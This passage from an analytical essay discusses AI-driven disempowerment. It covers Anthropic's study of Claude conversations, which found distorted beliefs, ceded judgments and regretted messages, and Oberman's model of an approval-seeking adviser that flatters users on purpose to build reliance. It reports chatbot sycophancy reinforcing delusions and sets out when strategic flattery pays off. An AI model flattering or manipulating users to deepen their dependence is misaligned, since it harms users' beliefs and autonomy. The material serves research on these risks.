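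The risk of disempowerment tended to be higher the more vulnerable the user was. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. The researchers add that when someone is in immediate danger, a chatbot should put their safety ahead of their independence.

The researchers also looked for signs that the risk had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720 in the sample, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, or about 270, they had taken an action they seemed to regret, often sending a message Claude had written. Some of them said afterwards, "It wasn't me." The true numbers could be higher, because people who regret a message may never tell Claude.

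### Change over time and users' ratings

Anthropic deletes most conversations after a limited period, so the researchers studied change over time using more than 500,000 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share of these conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The sharp increase came soon after Anthropic released two new models, but the rise continued for months and the researchers don't attribute it to any one cause. Conversations about high-risk topics became more common, and the risk also increased within those topics.

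Better models could produce part of this increase without disempowering more people. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 400 contain complaints about basic mistakes and 50 are disempowering. If a more capable model halves the complaints, users rate only 800 conversations, and the same 50 rise from 5% of the total to just over 6%.

For each of the three forms, users rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk more positively than average. Ratings fell well below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, partly because the researchers identified many of these cases from users' expressions of regret. Users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

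### Why deference isn't the same as disempowerment

Under the study's definition, deference disempowers a user only if she ends up with false beliefs, judgments that aren't hers, or actions that don't fit her values. Children can defer to their parents, patients to their doctors, and adults to somebody they choose to put in charge, without being disempowered. The researchers treat lost skill in the same way. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation hasn't been disempowered.

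The distinction is sensible, but the ratings can't fully capture it. On two of the three scales, a user can get a high rating just by deferring a lot. The study can therefore show how often people hand over personal decisions, but usually not whether doing so was a mistake.

Delegation alone is common. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups study its data with the same privacy tool. Anthropic (2026) reports that a Stanford team found people delegating consequential tasks, meaning ones that affect others or are hard to undo, in more than half of conversations. In nearly three-quarters, people set the direction, and they usually adapted Claude's output rather than using it unchanged. The groups were free to publish unwelcome results, but Anthropic had chosen groups it already had relationships with.

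### Is this a measure of gradual disempowerment?

*Who's in Charge?* predicts that the work of human-AI teams could drift away from human values, which connects individual conversations to the larger argument. The researchers also think small distortions can add up. For example, someone who quits her job because of a false belief makes her next decision from a position she wouldn't otherwise be in. But they describe gradual disempowerment as more permanent and structural than anything they measured, and say it could happen with or without situational disempowerment.

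The topics make the study's connection to gradual disempowerment look weak, at least for the economy. A programmer who lets Claude write all her code may be giving up the bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues worry about, but the study's first filter would probably discard her conversations as technical. The study finds the most risk in conversations about people's love lives, where no employer or government depends on their work. The findings fit the argument about culture better, because people form their values partly by talking about relationships and politics, and more of those conversations now involve AI.

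The definition also leaves out pervasive control. The claimant in the faultless welfare office understands her situation, dislikes it, and appeals. Her beliefs are accurate and her actions fit her values, so by this definition she isn't situationally disempowered at all, even though she has no chance of winning.

A bigger problem for the perfect machine concern is that so many of the alarming cases are failures, which fits the accident model. A chatbot that tells a frightened man his family is spying on him, for example, has given him false information. The accident model also fits Anthropic's statement that flattery, the most common cause of distorted beliefs, has become less frequent with each generation of models, though it hasn't gone away.

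However, Claude gave a moderate or severe rating to about 7,200 conversations for beliefs, compared with 7,883 for value judgments and 13,172 for actions. Some conversations are counted more than once, but about three-quarters of these ratings are for value judgments and actions, the two scales that depend mainly on delegation. Anthropic draws a similar conclusion from the pattern of the conversations, describing users as "voluntarily ceding" their agency and saying that reducing flattery is necessary but won't be enough.

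### If the advice were always right

Suppose a chatbot never says anything false and is never more confident than the evidence allows. It would tell the man who thinks his family is spying on him that a broken phone and a late reply aren't evidence of a plot. That could make him angry, and he might look for a more agreeable chatbot, but this one would no longer be reinforcing his delusion.

A woman who asked whether her partner was a narcissist would hear that nobody can tell from one side of an argument. Many of the cases in the study's values group would disappear too, because they are confident verdicts about people Claude knew only from the user's description. The share of cases that would remain if Claude were more accurate could therefore be much smaller than three-quarters, and the published summaries don't contain enough detail to estimate it.

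The remaining cases are people who hand over personal decisions and get good advice. Suppose the woman goes on to ask about everything, including whether to stay with her partner, which job to take and what to write to her sister. The chatbot predicts her so well that its advice matches what she would have chosen after long reflection, and she always follows it. She would get a severe rating for actions. But her beliefs are true and her actions fit her values, so by most of the study's definition the risk never becomes real.

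It is unclear whether her value judgments are still her own. The researchers say that people have to discover their values for themselves, and that an AI that substitutes its own judgments may disempower them even if its intentions are good. This chatbot substitutes a good prediction of her judgments, which isn't quite the same thing. The researchers' definition also concerns what happens to a person, not her capacities, and on that reading she has lost nothing as long as the predictions are right.

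If 70 of every 100 decisions fit her values when she decides alone and 95 do when she follows the chatbot's advice, she makes 25 fewer decisions that she would have reason to regret. A critic who says she is worse off has to count something besides how the decisions turn out, such as her autonomy, the skill she loses by not deciding, or the danger that the advice might change.

Real AI advice is still well short of a perfect adviser's. *Who's in Charge?* cites two randomised trials of sustained interaction with AI, and neither found a lasting benefit to people's well-being. So people who hand over decisions to AI today may be getting little in return.

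### A model in which reliance grows with use

Oberman's theoretical paper *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (August 2026) examines the danger that the advice might change. It considers an AI that can only talk. Such a system seems safe because people can ignore it, but they may gradually stop doing so. In one example, a driver asks for directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them, and a year later she can't work out the route on her own.

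The model tracks $\varepsilon$, the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each exchange it becomes

$$\varepsilon_{t+1}=(1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t+\eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

where $\eta$ is how much the message builds reliance and $\delta$ is how fast reliance fades. Reliance grows quickly at first and then more slowly, as fewer decisions remain to be handed over.

Oberman assumes that the adviser wants approval. It isn't trying to tell the truth or to serve the user, and it isn't trying to gain power either. Each round it can give the most helpful answer, which builds no reliance, or a more engaging and flattering one, which does. The flattering answer costs it $c$ in approval now. But a person who relies on the adviser second-guesses it less, so each extra unit of reliance earns $\alpha$ more approval in every later round. If the adviser values each round at $\gamma$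 times the one before, and reliance doesn't fade, its first flattering answer pays off when

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\alpha\eta>c$$

With Oberman's figures of $\alpha=1$, $\eta=0.01$ and $c=0.1$, one flattering answer lowers the adviser's reward by 0.1 at first, then raises it by 0.01 in each later round. An adviser with a $\gamma$ of 0.95 needs 15 later rounds to make up the loss. If the adviser's memory of the user is wiped every 15 rounds, resetting her reliance to zero, flattery never makes up the loss, but with 16 rounds it does. If the relationship has no end, the adviser flatters her for 64 rounds, by which time she follows its advice 47% of the time, and then goes back to being helpful. A more patient adviser, with a $\gamma$ of 0.99, keeps flattering her until she follows its advice 90% of the time.

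This adviser has the wrong goal, so the result is closer to a specification error than to a perfect machine. It is unclear whether real chatbots resemble it. The users' ratings suggest that training on approval could reward disempowering answers. But *Who's in Charge?* also tested a preference model, a program that developers use in training to score answers by how much people would like them. On 360 invented conversations, choosing the answers it scored highest didn't much change how common disempowering ones were. That experiment covered only single replies, so it couldn't have detected a strategy that takes 64 rounds.

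Oberman's user is also unusually forgiving. In his main example, she would always choose a difficult but worthwhile task if left alone, but both kinds of answer steer her towards an easier one that she considers worthless. She never notices, and her approval keeps rising. The conversation study suggests that people can be this forgiving about false beliefs, but not about messages they regret sending.

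For an accurate adviser, the more important assumption is that the most helpful answer builds no reliance. The driver in the paper's example comes to depend on her directions because they are usually right. Suppose instead that each good answer builds reliance at a rate of $\eta = 0.01$, and reliance fades at a rate of $\delta = 0.002$. Reliance would then level off at $\eta/(\eta+\delta)$, or 83%, without any flattery or plan to make anyone dependent.

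Oberman considers a benevolent adviser that always recommends what the person would have done anyway. The person gets the same results she would have had alone. But if she follows the adviser 83% of the time, she could guarantee herself only 17% of that value were it to turn against her. By this measure she has lost most of her power without suffering any harm, much like the slave with a kind master.

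The guarantee assumes that she would keep following the adviser just as often after its advice turned bad. A driver whose directions took her into a lake would presumably start checking them again. She would be slower to notice a route that was ten minutes too long, and slower still to notice bad advice about whom to marry, because she would never find out how the alternative would have gone.
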